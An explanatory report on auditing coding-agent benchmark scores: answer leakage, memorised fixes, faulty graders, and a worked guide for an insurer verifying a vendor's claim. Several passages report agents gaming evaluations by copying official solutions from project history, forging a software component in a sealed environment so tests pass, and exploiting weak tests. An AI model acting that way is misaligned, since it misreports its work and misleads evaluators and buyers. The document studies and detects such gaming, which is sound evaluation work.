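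- Retrieval during the test: the agent had a way to search, the prompt contained something to search for, and nothing blocked the route.
- Harness leakage: answers or hidden tests got into the prompts, examples, harness or grader inputs.

They applied this scheme to nine configurations on HAL, each a benchmark with one or two of its harnesses. They rated each channel open, partial, closed or unknown. They rated a channel closed only if there was complete evidence against it, so a missing trace led to a rating of unknown. They recorded confirmed incidents separately.

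None of the 27 ratings was "closed". Training exposure was rated "partial" for all nine configurations because the researchers could not establish for any of them whether the material was old enough for the models to have trained on it. The table gives the ratings for the other two channels.

| Benchmark on HAL | Retrieval | Harness leakage | Confirmed incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | Open | Open | Harness leak, current version |
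| SciCode | Open | Open | Harness leak, current version |
| tau-bench airline | Partial | Open | Harness leak, current version |
| USACO | Open | Open | Harness leak, earlier version |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Open | Partial | Not established |
| GAIA | Open | Unknown | Not established |
| Online Mind2Web | Open | Unknown | Not established |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Open | Unknown | Not established |
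| ScienceAgentBench | Partial | Partial | None found |

The result of zero out of 27 follows largely from the strict rule, because it is hardly ever possible to prove that no model trained on a public benchmark. The four confirmed incidents are more serious, and all of them are harness leaks. Yang and colleagues were just as strict about confirming incidents. They left GAIA's status open even though HAL's own records list 29 visits to websites with copies of it, because those visits came from the generalist harness and the audit covered a different one.

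To see how easily an agent could find the answers online, they ran 40 web searches for 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini. In 35 searches, the top ten results included a page about the task. Seven searches led directly to the solution and 23 led to part of it. An agent with web access could therefore find many of the answers, but this doesn't show that any agent on the leaderboard did.

These ratings involve a good deal of judgment. Two of the researchers rated everything separately and agreed on 90 of 117 detailed questions. They agreed on whether an incident had occurred and through which channel for only four of the nine configurations before they discussed the evidence. The first author proposed how to settle each disagreement and the second accepted all but one proposal, so the final ratings are less independent than two separate readings would be.

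The audit is most useful for separating three claims. An open channel means that answers could have leaked, and a trace or harness code that contains an answer shows that they did. Neither shows that the leak raised the score. SciCode has a confirmed leak in its tool-calling harness, but o4-mini solved fewer problems in what seems to be that harness than in a simpler one. HAL's airline scores may be too high because of a leak, but the audit gives no estimate of how much.

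### A test for remembered answers

A trace doesn't show whether a model saw the answer in training, because a model that remembers a fix just writes it down. Researchers have to look for signs of this in how well the model performs. Liang and colleagues found that models were much better at naming the file that needed fixing on SWE-bench Verified than on tasks from elsewhere. The models may remember the benchmark, or its tasks may be easier because people picked them for their clarity.

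To make the comparison fairer, Yang and colleagues matched each benchmark task with another bug fix from the same project that was not in SWE-bench. The two fixes had to be at most a year apart and similar in the length of the problem report and the number of files changed. They also excluded pairs in which either report named the file that needed changing, as almost a third of the benchmark reports did. Of 199 pairs, 100 remained.

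The researchers then gave two models the project's name and the problem report, but no tools, and asked them to name up to three files that the fix would change.

| Model | Benchmark tasks | Matched tasks | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 | −3 to 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 | −7 to 21 |

Both gaps are in the direction that memory would produce, but both intervals include zero. Giving each of the ten projects equal weight widened GPT-4.1's interval to between −12 and 33 points. The test was too small to settle the question. Judging by the width of the first interval, detecting a true gap of ten points 80% of the time would take about 350 pairs.

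The design could also understate or overstate the effect of memory. The matched tasks are also public and older than GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may remember some of them too, which would hide part of the effect. The benchmark's problem reports may still be clearer than those of the matched tasks, which would create a gap without any memory. Even a definite gap in naming files would not show that any pass rate was too high, because an agent with tools can usually find the right file by searching.

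In a second test, the models had to reproduce the key lines of the real fix. Yang and colleagues checked the scoring program against human readers before relying on it. The readers found five responses that reproduced part of a fix, but the program caught only one of them. Both responses it flagged for DeepSeek were false alarms. The researchers therefore rightly drew no conclusion about how often models reproduce fixes from memory.

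### Missing traces and mistaken detectors

Trace audits can only cover runs whose traces someone has kept and shared. IQuest-Coder's error was found because its developer published everything, while a competitor that published only a score would have avoided that scrutiny. Terminal-Bench removes this advantage on its leaderboard by requiring a trace for every passing run. But the submitter's own software usually writes the trace and may leave out what happened during setup or inside a compiled program. If a solution was stored in encrypted form, as in OB-1, the trace might show the model entering the right answer without showing where it came from.

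Detectors also flag some honest runs by mistake, and this matters most when cheating is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of copied runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 60% of runs are copied, about 96% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% are copied, about 15% of its flags are correct. An evaluator who expects little cheating therefore has to check the flags by hand.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much and then reducing the false alarms. CAISI combined the verdicts of several models, had people confirm each successful case, and got much better results after showing the reviewing models the intended solution. CAISI still warns that its tool may have missed cases. Jain gives no error rate for Cursor's auditor, although the drops in the sealed reruns suggest that much of what it flagged was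 real. Lu and colleagues compared theirs with a human reader on only eight runs, and the two agreed on all of them.

Comparing an agent's final code with the official fix takes less work than reading traces. SWE-bench (2025) describes a script that did this for every submission to two of its leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of an agent's answers contained the exact official fix, and the highest normal figure was 13%. Some answers will match by chance, because a one-line bug may have one obvious fix. A submission called Honeycomb had a match rate of 78.7%, but its developers had uploaded 2,236 answers instead of 500, and only 16 of the 500 that counted matched. The extra answers looked like official solutions included by accident. SWE-bench now plans to ask for an explanation when more than 20% of answers match, which is fairer than treating a match as proof of copying.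 The script would miss an agent that copied a fix and then rewrote it.

Limiting what agents can access prevents many of these problems. Epoch AI says on its SWE-bench page that it runs the benchmark without network access and deletes all project history after the date of the problem report. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. But sealing the environment can prompt new shortcuts. When Dan and colleagues cut off the internet, some agents forged a software component they could no longer download. Their work passed the tests in the environment containing the forgery, but failed when the researchers moved only the submitted code to a clean copy and reran the tests.

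## Checking whether passes and failures were graded correctly

An agent can work honestly, in an environment with no leaks, and still get the wrong grade. Overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, usually because they check for a detail missing from the task description. Scores rise when weak tests accept wrong or unfinished work. Many benchmarks contain both kinds of test, so the errors partly cancel out, and a plausible total score is not evidence that the individual grades are right.

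Suppose an agent's work is correct on a share *q* of tasks. If the grader rejects a share *a* of the correct work and accepts a share *b* of the wrong work, the pass rate is

$$s = q(1-a) + (1-q)\,b = b + (1-a-b)\,q$$

Grading code can fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. If each error rate is the same for every agent and the two rates add up to less than 100%, the better agent still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. For example, if the code fails 10% of correct answers and passes 20% of wrong ones, agents that are right on 60% and 70% of tasks score 62% and 69%.

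Grading errors can change the ranking of agents when the error rates differ between them. Suppose a grader never accepts wrong work but rejects 10% of one agent's correct work and 2% of another's. If the first agent is right on 70% of tasks and the second on 66%, the first scores 63% and ranks below the second, which scores about 65%. Error rates are likely to differ in practice, because a model that remembers the official solution tends to use the names that a strict test looks for, and a model that does the bare minimum gains the most from weak tests.

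### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the audit behind that decision. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

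The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 26, they checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining seven had other problems.

One of the 49 tasks is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that the diagrams show the types programmers have declared. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A working solution that uses another name fails as soon as the tests load. One of the 26 tasks comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The original developer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three, but the task description covers only one.

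The 59.4% rate does not apply to all 500 tasks. OpenAI sampled tasks that o3 did not reliably pass, and a test that rejects correct work is one reason a model keeps failing. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Since o3 could reliably pass the 362 tasks outside the sample, their tests can't be impossibly strict. They could still be weak, but the audit did not examine them.

If no model could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the maximum score would be 83.6%. Grok 4.6 scores at least 93% in Vals AI's tests, so it must be passing many of the faulty tasks. It may have guessed the hidden requirements correctly or learned them beforehand.

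### Fixes that the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this option around version 4.1, and its solution used the option. A model that wasn't trained on Django's release notes could have produced an equally good solution and failed. Strict tests therefore increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, because it is more likely to pass if its training data included details of the official solution.

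To search for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the official fix and adjusted its approach based on the replies. A judging model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer to the other model.

All three models reproduced official fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the task's description and fix, including the line numbers. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. The published example for GPT-5.2 is a little weaker, because the question included a hint from which a programmer could guess most of the fix. But the model also stated that the fix handled missing passwords, which the hint did not mention.

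These examples are good evidence that the models had seen some of the benchmark in training. They don't show how many points this added, and OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected. The 31 near-impossible tasks amount to 6.2 points, but GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of those answers, and memory may also have helped it on ordinary tasks. The comparison with matched bug fixes by Yang, Qin and colleagues was too small to determine the size of the effect. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure during training therefore goes beyond its published evidence.

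### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models explain only part of the rise, because later entries also used different harnesses and limits from the first ones. Some later passes were also copied. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) caught agents taking official solutions from the projects' history.

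An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

- Investigator agents ran the tests and studied the failed attempts, several times for each task. A researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers looked at each task and formed their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

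OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and sorted the faults into four kinds:

| Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Strict tests that enforce details missing from the prompt | Lowers them |
| Prompts that leave out requirements the hidden tests enforce | Lowers them |
| Misleading prompts that contradict the tests or suggest the wrong behaviour | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests that check only part of the requested feature | Raises them |

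Models can pass some broken tasks. The engineers named low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. About 180 other tasks had a fault that mainly lowers scores. If those were all impossible, no model could score above about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%. It must have passed dozens of tasks that the engineers considered unfair, whether by guessing well, remembering the fix or copying it.

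The estimates for low coverage (9.4% from the engineers and 4.1% from the agent-assisted review) are probably too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts and a weak test produces fewer failures to investigate. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, avoids this problem by auditing 100 random tasks, and it found that lenient tests were very common. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an address. Another task's tests preserve an old bug by expecting the wrong answer from an "is not one of" operator, so a correct solution fails. Claude did much of the reading for this audit, and some of the findings may be mistaken.

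OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for that use. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Neither of OpenAI's audits rescored the models on the sound tasks, so the audits are evidence about the level of scores but not about how the models rank.

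### Terminal-Bench before and after repair

Measuring how faulty tasks affect a ranking requires repairing them and running the agents again. Buchanan and colleagues did this for Terminal-Bench 2.0. They found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, although the benchmark had gone through careful human review before release. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. Twelve had broken because outside software or websites had changed, and eight had too little memory, time or other resources. Some tasks had more than one defect. Terminal-Bench (2026) credits many of the fixes to users' reports, and the company Z.ai had already worked on 11 of the tasks.

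The researchers ran 19 agents on both versions. The table shows average pass rates for the five tasks that improved most and the one that fell most.

| Task | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

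On the five tasks that improved, agents had often produced valid solutions that the old tests rejected. Repairing these tasks adds about 3.4 points to an average agent's score, out of roughly 4.2 points for all 28 repairs. On the last task, the old test passed work that the repaired test rejects. The task's setup was broken, which left the old test with no correct answer to compare against.

After the repairs, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points and moved up three places, while the two weakest agents lost points. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solved hard tasks. Still, the order of the 19 agents barely changed. The Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979.

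How someone repairs a task also affects how hard it is. When the instructions and the test disagreed, Z.ai changed the instructions to match the test, which gives the agent part of the answer. Buchanan and colleagues more often relaxed the test to accept any correct solution. Two repaired versions of a benchmark can therefore give different scores even if neither contains a fault.

Models helped find the defects, but they were not reliable enough to use without human review. The automated audit flagged 35 tasks, of which the team eventually repaired 20 (57.1%). Those 20 were 71.4% of all the tasks the team repaired. These figures may overstate the audit's accuracy, because the team used its results in deciding which tasks to repair. On another collection of tasks, human reviewers confirmed 12 of the audit's 14 flags but also found defects it had missed.

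### New tests for accepted work

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, went further and let models overturn individual grades. Their system, TestJack, checks work that a benchmark has already accepted:

1. An auditing model sets up three copies of the project, one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one with neither.
2. It splits the task text into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover.
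3. It searches the submission for code that the official tests never run, for attempts to game the tests and for ordinary mistakes.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test, which must pass on the reference solution and fail on the submission.
5. A second model keeps the test only if the task text calls for the behaviour it checks. This reviewer may not use the reference solution to work out what the task requires.

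A submission fails the audit if it fails any of the remaining tests. Tests are better than a judging model's opinion because anyone who doubts a verdict can run them.

The researchers collected 8,862 runs by leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five benchmarks. The official graders accepted 4,487 of them. TestJack rejected 1,545 of these (34.4%), which lowered the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

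| Benchmark | Accepted runs | Share that failed the audit | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

The headline rate of 34.4% is mostly due to DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the runs that failed the audit. Without DeepSWE, the rate is 18.6%. The SWE-Marathon result comes from only two tasks. The SWE-bench results come from a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the differences between benchmarks may partly reflect which models ran on them.

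Some grading errors are hard to dispute. One SWE-bench Pro task requires adding a database column to Navidrome, a music server, to store the locations of album artwork. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that uses the column but never created it. The submission passed because the only test that counted towards the grade checks whether the program finds an image file in a folder.

A second case is less clear. The task was to move users' notes on books without losing any that conflict, and to report the number of failures. The submission reported one failure no matter how many conflicts there were, and the official test contains exactly one conflict. The submission also cancelled the whole move instead of moving the notes that had no conflict. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could read the task text as allowing this, and they do not claim that the model cheated on purpose.

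### What TestJack assumes

TestJack depends on an assumption about every task, which concerns the behaviour that each part of the task covers:

$$\text{official tests} \subseteq \text{task text} \subseteq \text{reference solution}$$

The assumption is that the tests check only what the task requires and that the reference solution does everything the task requires. OpenAI's audits found many SWE-bench tasks whose tests check things the task doesn't require. When the reference solution doesn't do everything required, TestJack discards valid tests because the solution can't pass them. For example, the reference solution for the "is not one of" task is faulty, so TestJack would discard a test that required the right answer.

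Yao and colleagues state these limits and set such tasks aside as a separate problem, but the limits affect how we should read the corrected pass rate. TestJack never examines the 4,375 runs that the official graders rejected, some of which were probably correct. The 33.2% figure is therefore corrected for weak tests but not for overly strict ones. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's engineers mostly found faults that lower scores, so the true pass rate there may well be higher than 36.4%.

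The reference solution also can't show what an ambiguous task requires, because it implements only one reading wherever the text is unclear. A new test can wrongly require that reading. TestJack's reviewer is meant to prevent this, and TestJack also has a rule for requirements that the text only implies. If more than half of the models with accepted runs don't meet such a requirement, TestJack attributes the failure to the task and not the submission. This rule cleared 30 accepted runs on a DeepSWE task that never defines what a certain setting should report when automatic scrolling is off.

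The rule is sensible but crude. Models may all skip a clear requirement because their training rewarded them only for passing tests, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The rule also works badly when only one model is tested. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model on the two SWE-bench benchmarks, so if the researchers applied the rule there as written, it would excuse the model from almost any implied requirement it consistently skipped. That may be one reason the rate for SWE-bench Verified is so low.

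The paper doesn't report how often people would agree with TestJack's verdicts. The closest thing to an error rate comes from comparing TestJack with a cheaper version, which audits up to three runs of each task and applies the resulting tests to the other runs. On three of the benchmarks, the cheaper version failed 1,863 runs and the full version failed 1,265, but only about 916 runs failed under both. More than 900 runs therefore failed a test that the reference solution passes, but the full version passed them when it audited them individually.

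Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguous tasks, which they found in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The individual audits may also have missed real faults, which would make 34.4% too low. Either way, the verdict on a run depends a good deal on which tests the auditing model happens to write. I would treat the figure as strong evidence that weak tests are common on these benchmarks, but only as a rough estimate of how common.

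### Whether the ranking survives

TestJack's results are not broken down by model, so they don't show whether regrading would change the ranking. In the earlier *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 accepted solutions from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the solutions. All 30 agents changed position, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, well below Terminal-Bench's 0.958. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

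These tests come from the reference solution more directly than TestJack's do. The researchers inspected them by hand, found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks would reject valid alternative solutions, and corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks raises the correlation to 0.86 and cuts the average drop from 14.6 points to 11.2.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable too. In the paper's main example, 25 solutions fail because they don't convert a database password to text, which matters only if someone enters the password as a number. The paper's summary of the task doesn't mention numeric passwords. This may help explain why Yu and colleagues rejected about 20% of accepted work on SWE-bench Verified while TestJack rejected only 7.6%, although the two projects also tested different agents. *UTBoost* (2025), an older attempt to add tests, found insufficient tests in only 26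 of the benchmark's tasks.

The two correlations conflict less than they seem to, because the 19 agents on Terminal-Bench differ widely in ability, while the 30 agents in the other study are all near the top of one leaderboard. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified task by task and found no statistically significant difference between any of the 29 pairs of neighbours. Regrading was bound to reorder such closely matched agents, even if the new tests were not biased for or against any of them.

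Regrading the same tasks with the new tests lowered the leader's score by 16.6 points and the runner-up's by 12.0. The 4.6-point difference equals 23 tasks, and it turned the leader's 1.4-point lead into a 3.2-point deficit.

The same could happen to the DeepSWE scores from September 2026. Muse Spark 1.3 led GPT-6 Astra by about one and a half tasks out of 113, and TestJack failed 43.5% of the accepted runs by earlier models on that benchmark. A small difference in how often the two models benefit from weak tests could reverse that lead. Muse Spark's nine-task lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is safer, but a difference as large as the one between the two SWE-bench leaders would remove about half of it.

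## How to check a vendor's score independently

Suppose an insurer wants software to triage claims by deciding whether to pay each one at once, send it to an adjuster or refer it to fraud investigators. Vendor A advertises a pass rate of 84% on a public benchmark of 500 past claims and credits its own language model. This example is invented, but real vendors often advertise scores this way.

The model's skill is only one possible explanation for the 84% score. The checks below test the others, ordered roughly from least to most effort, because a bad result early on can make the later checks unnecessary.

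| Check | Rival explanation it tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for the configuration and traces | The score is the best of many runs, or answers leaked | A few emails and a day or two of reading |
| 2. Run a script with no model | Simple rules pass most of the tasks | A day or two of programming |
| 3. Rerun the model in a locked harness | The vendor's harness produced the score | Up to a week of setup, plus model fees |
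| 4. Test two models in two harnesses | The harness happens to suit one model | About four times the fees of one rerun |
| 5. Equalise the budgets | One system had more time, tokens or attempts | Further reruns |
| 6. Regrade passes and failures by hand | The grader is wrong | Several days of expert time |
| 7. Use private tasks | The model saw the benchmark in training, or the vendor tuned the harness to it | Weeks of collecting and labelling |

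Staff time usually costs more than running the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues spent $215.79 on the 1,800 attempts in their three-by-three grid, and runs in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $1.84 each. At those rates, testing two models in two harnesses on 500 tasks would cost between about $240 and $3,700. But before the leaderboard's shared test runner existed, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week.

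### Asking for the configuration and traces

Marie complains that vendors publish scores with little information about the harness, prompts, tools and sampling. The insurer should ask for all of these, along with the exact model version, the reasoning setting, the time and token limits, and the number of attempts per claim. It should also ask how many variants the vendor tested before choosing this one, since vendors rarely volunteer this.

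The traces should cover both failures and passes, with a result for every task. NIST (2025) encourages evaluators to use AI tools to search traces for cheating and to share what they find. The insurer should do the same with its own runs, starting with about 20 tasks. HAL's team found the leak in its tau-bench harness by analysing logs, but only after spending a significant amount on the runs.

A vendor may refuse to share its traces because its prompts are trade secrets. That isn't evidence of cheating, and a confidentiality agreement may solve the problem. If it doesn't, the insurer can still run most of the other checks. Even complete traces don't show whether the model's training data included the test cases (contamination).

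### Running a script with no model

The insurer's programmer writes a short script. It pays small claims with complete documents, refers claims with contradictory dates to the fraud team, and sends the rest to an adjuster. It scores 70%, or 350 of the 500 claims.

So most of this benchmark doesn't require a language model. A's system beats the script by 14 points out of a possible 30. The 150 claims that the script got wrong deserve a separate score. If A's system passes everything the script passes, it solves 70 of those 150, or 47%. If it fails some of the claims the script passes, it solves more than 70. The insurer has results for each claim, so it can count how many of the 150 the system solved.

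The script's score doesn't measure how much of A's score comes from similar rules inside A's harness. Even if the script scores low, A's harness may contain better rules than the ones the programmer thought of in two days. The insurer can test this by running A's harness with a very weak model, or with a dummy program that always gives the same reply. If the dummy scores 80%, A's model contributes very little.

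### Swapping the harness and the model

Next, the insurer runs A's model in a plain locked harness and gets 74%. A's harness adds ten points to its score, but it might add less to another model's, so the insurer runs a rival's model in both harnesses.

| | A's harness | Plain harness | Gain from A's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 84 | 74 | 10 |
| Rival's model | 83 | 73 | 10 |
| A's model's lead | 1 | 1 | |

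The three effects are

$$\text{harness} = \frac{(84-74)+(83-73)}{2} = 10$$

$$\text{model} = \frac{(84-83)+(74-73)}{2} = 1$$

$$\text{interaction} = (84-74)-(83-73) = 0$$

Vendor A's harness adds ten points to either model's score, while Vendor A's model scores one point higher than the competitor's in either harness. The advertisement attributes the whole score to the model, but the competitor's model scores almost as high in the same harness.

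If the rival's model had instead scored 75 in A's harness, that harness would add ten points to A's model but only two to the rival's, an interaction of eight points. Most of A's advantage would then come from pairing its model with its harness, and the average harness effect of six points would not be accurate for either model.

In the plain harness, the two models beat the script by only three or four points, so the insurer would have little reason to pay for a model. In A's harness, they beat it by 13 or 14. The ten-point difference is the gain from replacing the plain harness with A's when there is a model in it. Only the dummy program can show how A's harness does without one.

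Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider a two-by-two grid like this the smallest valid design. They would keep the task order, environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules the same throughout. The insurer should also use a single provider for each model, because HAL's team found that aggregators such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to many providers, could supply differently compressed versions of a model under one name.

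If Vendor A doesn't allow a rival's model in its harness, the insurer can still compare the two models in the plain harness and in another public one, but it won't know whether A's harness would help the rival's model. Even a complete grid covers only two harnesses and two models.

### How many tasks are enough

A one-point lead on 500 claims is five claims. To see whether that could be luck, the insurer needs to know how often the two systems disagree, meaning that one passes a claim and the other fails it. If they disagree on a share *d* of *n* tasks, and the difference between their scores is small, the 95% margin on that difference is about

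$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If the two models' results differ on 20% of tasks, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is 8.8 points for 100 tasks and 3.9 points for 500. A's model leads by one point, give or take 3.9, so the rival's model could easily be the better one. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 7,700 tasks.

The harness result is much more certain. At the same rate of disagreement, the ten-point gain has a margin of error of about 3.8 points on 500 tasks. On 100 tasks the margin would be 8.5 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from 1.5 to 18.5 points. The interaction is the least certain of the three results because it is a difference between two differences. If the harness helps the two models on unrelated claims, the interaction's margin on 500 tasks is about five points, so "no interaction" here means only that there is probably no large interaction.

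These margins assume a paired comparison, in which both systems attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard set of claims lowers both scores and mostly cancels out. If their results were unrelated, two systems scoring 84% and 83% would disagree on about 28% of claims, and the margin on 500 claims would be 4.6 points, the same as with two separate sets. Similar systems tend to disagree less, and at 10% disagreement the margin falls to 2.8 points. Calculating the margin requires both systems' results for each task, because the rate of disagreement can't be worked out from two published totals.

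Some of the disagreement is only the variation between runs of the same system. Liu and Han's reruns, for example, changed the outcome of a median of 13% of hard programming tasks. If each system disagrees with its own rerun on a share *r* of tasks, and each runs *k* times, the margin on the difference between their average scores becomes

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d-r+r/k}{n}}$$

The table uses 20% for *d* and 13% for *r*. Claims triage may vary less between runs than programming does.

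| Tasks | One run each | Three runs each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Adding new tasks reduces the margin of error more than repeating runs on the same tasks. One run on 500 tasks gives a margin of 3.9 points, while five runs on 100 tasks cost the same in model fees and give a margin of 6.1 points. Repeated runs are most useful when the insurer has run out of good tasks or needs to know whether the system would treat the same claim differently on another day.

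### Equalising the budgets

Vendor A's harness may owe its ten-point lead over the plain harness to extra computation. Suppose it runs the model three times on each claim and takes a majority vote, while the plain harness runs it once. The insurer should give the plain harness three attempts and the same vote. If the plain harness's score rises from 74% to 81%, extra computation accounts for seven of the ten points, and the insurer could get those seven without buying A's harness.

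Grading only the most common of several answers can change even a nearly perfect score. A model from Vidraft, a Korean AI company, leads Hugging Face's board for AIME 2026, a mathematics test, with a score of 100. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) explains that the model answered each question 16 times and only its most common answer counted. Its average accuracy was 98.75%. The best rival scored 97.7%, so if that was also an average, the lead is about one point rather than 2.3.

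No single budget is fair in every respect. Equal token limits favour a model that writes briefly, and equal time limits favour one that runs on fast machines. The insurer cares about the cost per claim and how long customers wait, so it should set the same limits on those for every system, without restricting how each system works within them. It should also test at more than one budget, because a larger budget doesn't always produce a model's best score. HAL found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of its comparisons. On one of HAL's science benchmarks, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

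Matching the budgets still leaves open whether the grader was right.

### Regrading passes and failures by hand

On 500 claims, A's system has 420 passes and 80 failures. The insurer draws 50 of each at random and gives them to experienced claims handlers, who don't know which system made the decision or what the grader thought of it. Suppose they judge five of the passes to be wrong and ten of the failures to be right. The corrected score is

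$$0.84 \times 0.90 + 0.16 \times 0.20 = 0.788$$

or about 79%. Its margin is about seven points, nearly all of it from the sample of passes, because passes make up most of the score. The next hours of regrading should therefore go to passes. Even if the handlers had found no errors in 50 passes, as many as 6% of all passes could still be wrong.

When comparing two systems, the best claims to regrade are those on which they disagree, since only these create the gap between their scores. If they disagree on 20% of the claims, that means regrading about 100. The handlers should also check some claims that both systems passed, in case the grader wrongly passed one of the systems.

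Two handlers should judge each claim independently. If they often disagree, the benchmark's categories are probably ambiguous. The handlers should also read the system's logs to see how it reached each decision. HAL's log analysis showed that some agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card. A triage system could choose the right queue after sending a customer's medical records to the wrong person.

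Hand grading is slow, taking each handler perhaps 15 minutes per claim. It also can't show whether the system would do as well on claims that nobody outside the insurer has seen.

### Using private tasks

The insurer's best test is its own recent claims. It can take 300 closed claims from after the model's training cutoff and remove the customers' identities. Anthropic describes an evaluation as an input plus grading logic applied to the output. The claims are the input, but the grading is harder because past decisions contain adjusters' mistakes, and a system that repeated them would score well. Someone has to review the decisions before they are used as the correct answers.

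A system may score lower on private claims because the insurer's claims are harder, so a drop doesn't prove contamination or tuning. The script is a useful comparison because it can't have memorised anything. Suppose A's system falls from 84% to 72%. If the script falls from 70% to 58%, the new claims are probably harder for both. If the script stays at 70%, A's advantage has shrunk from 14 points to 2, and contamination or tuning is a likely explanation. This comparison works only if the programmer hasn't adjusted the script's rules to either set of claims.

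If two systems disagree on 20% of 300 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about five points. Running the tasks through a vendor's service makes them less secret, so the insurer needs a contract that forbids training on them. It should also keep some claims in reserve for the next purchase and avoid telling the vendor which tasks the system failed.

### A locked harness or each model's best harness

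A locked harness runs every model the same way, but its design can still handicap some of them, as CORE-Agent seems to have done with Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing each model in its best harness avoids this and comes closer to what customers can buy. But it also rewards the vendor that spent the most on tuning, and the best of several scores is usually inflated by luck. It would be fairer to give each model the same amount of tuning on separate tasks and then publish the score from a fresh run, but this is expensive and hardly anyone does it.

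A's harness and the plain one treat the two models alike, but the insurer's grid is still weak because nobody has tried the rival's model in the rival's own harness. It might score 88 there. If the rival sells a harness, the insurer should add it to the grid before concluding that A's system is the better product.

The locked comparison is more useful to a company that plans to build its own harness, because that company is choosing a model to put into its own software. It should check the traces for replies in the wrong format, cut-off answers and timeouts. If these are common for only one of the models, the harness is probably lowering that model's score. A company buying a finished product should compare the products as their vendors sell them. If the two comparisons disagree about which model is better, any claim that one is better should name the harness.

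### When the buyer wants the whole system

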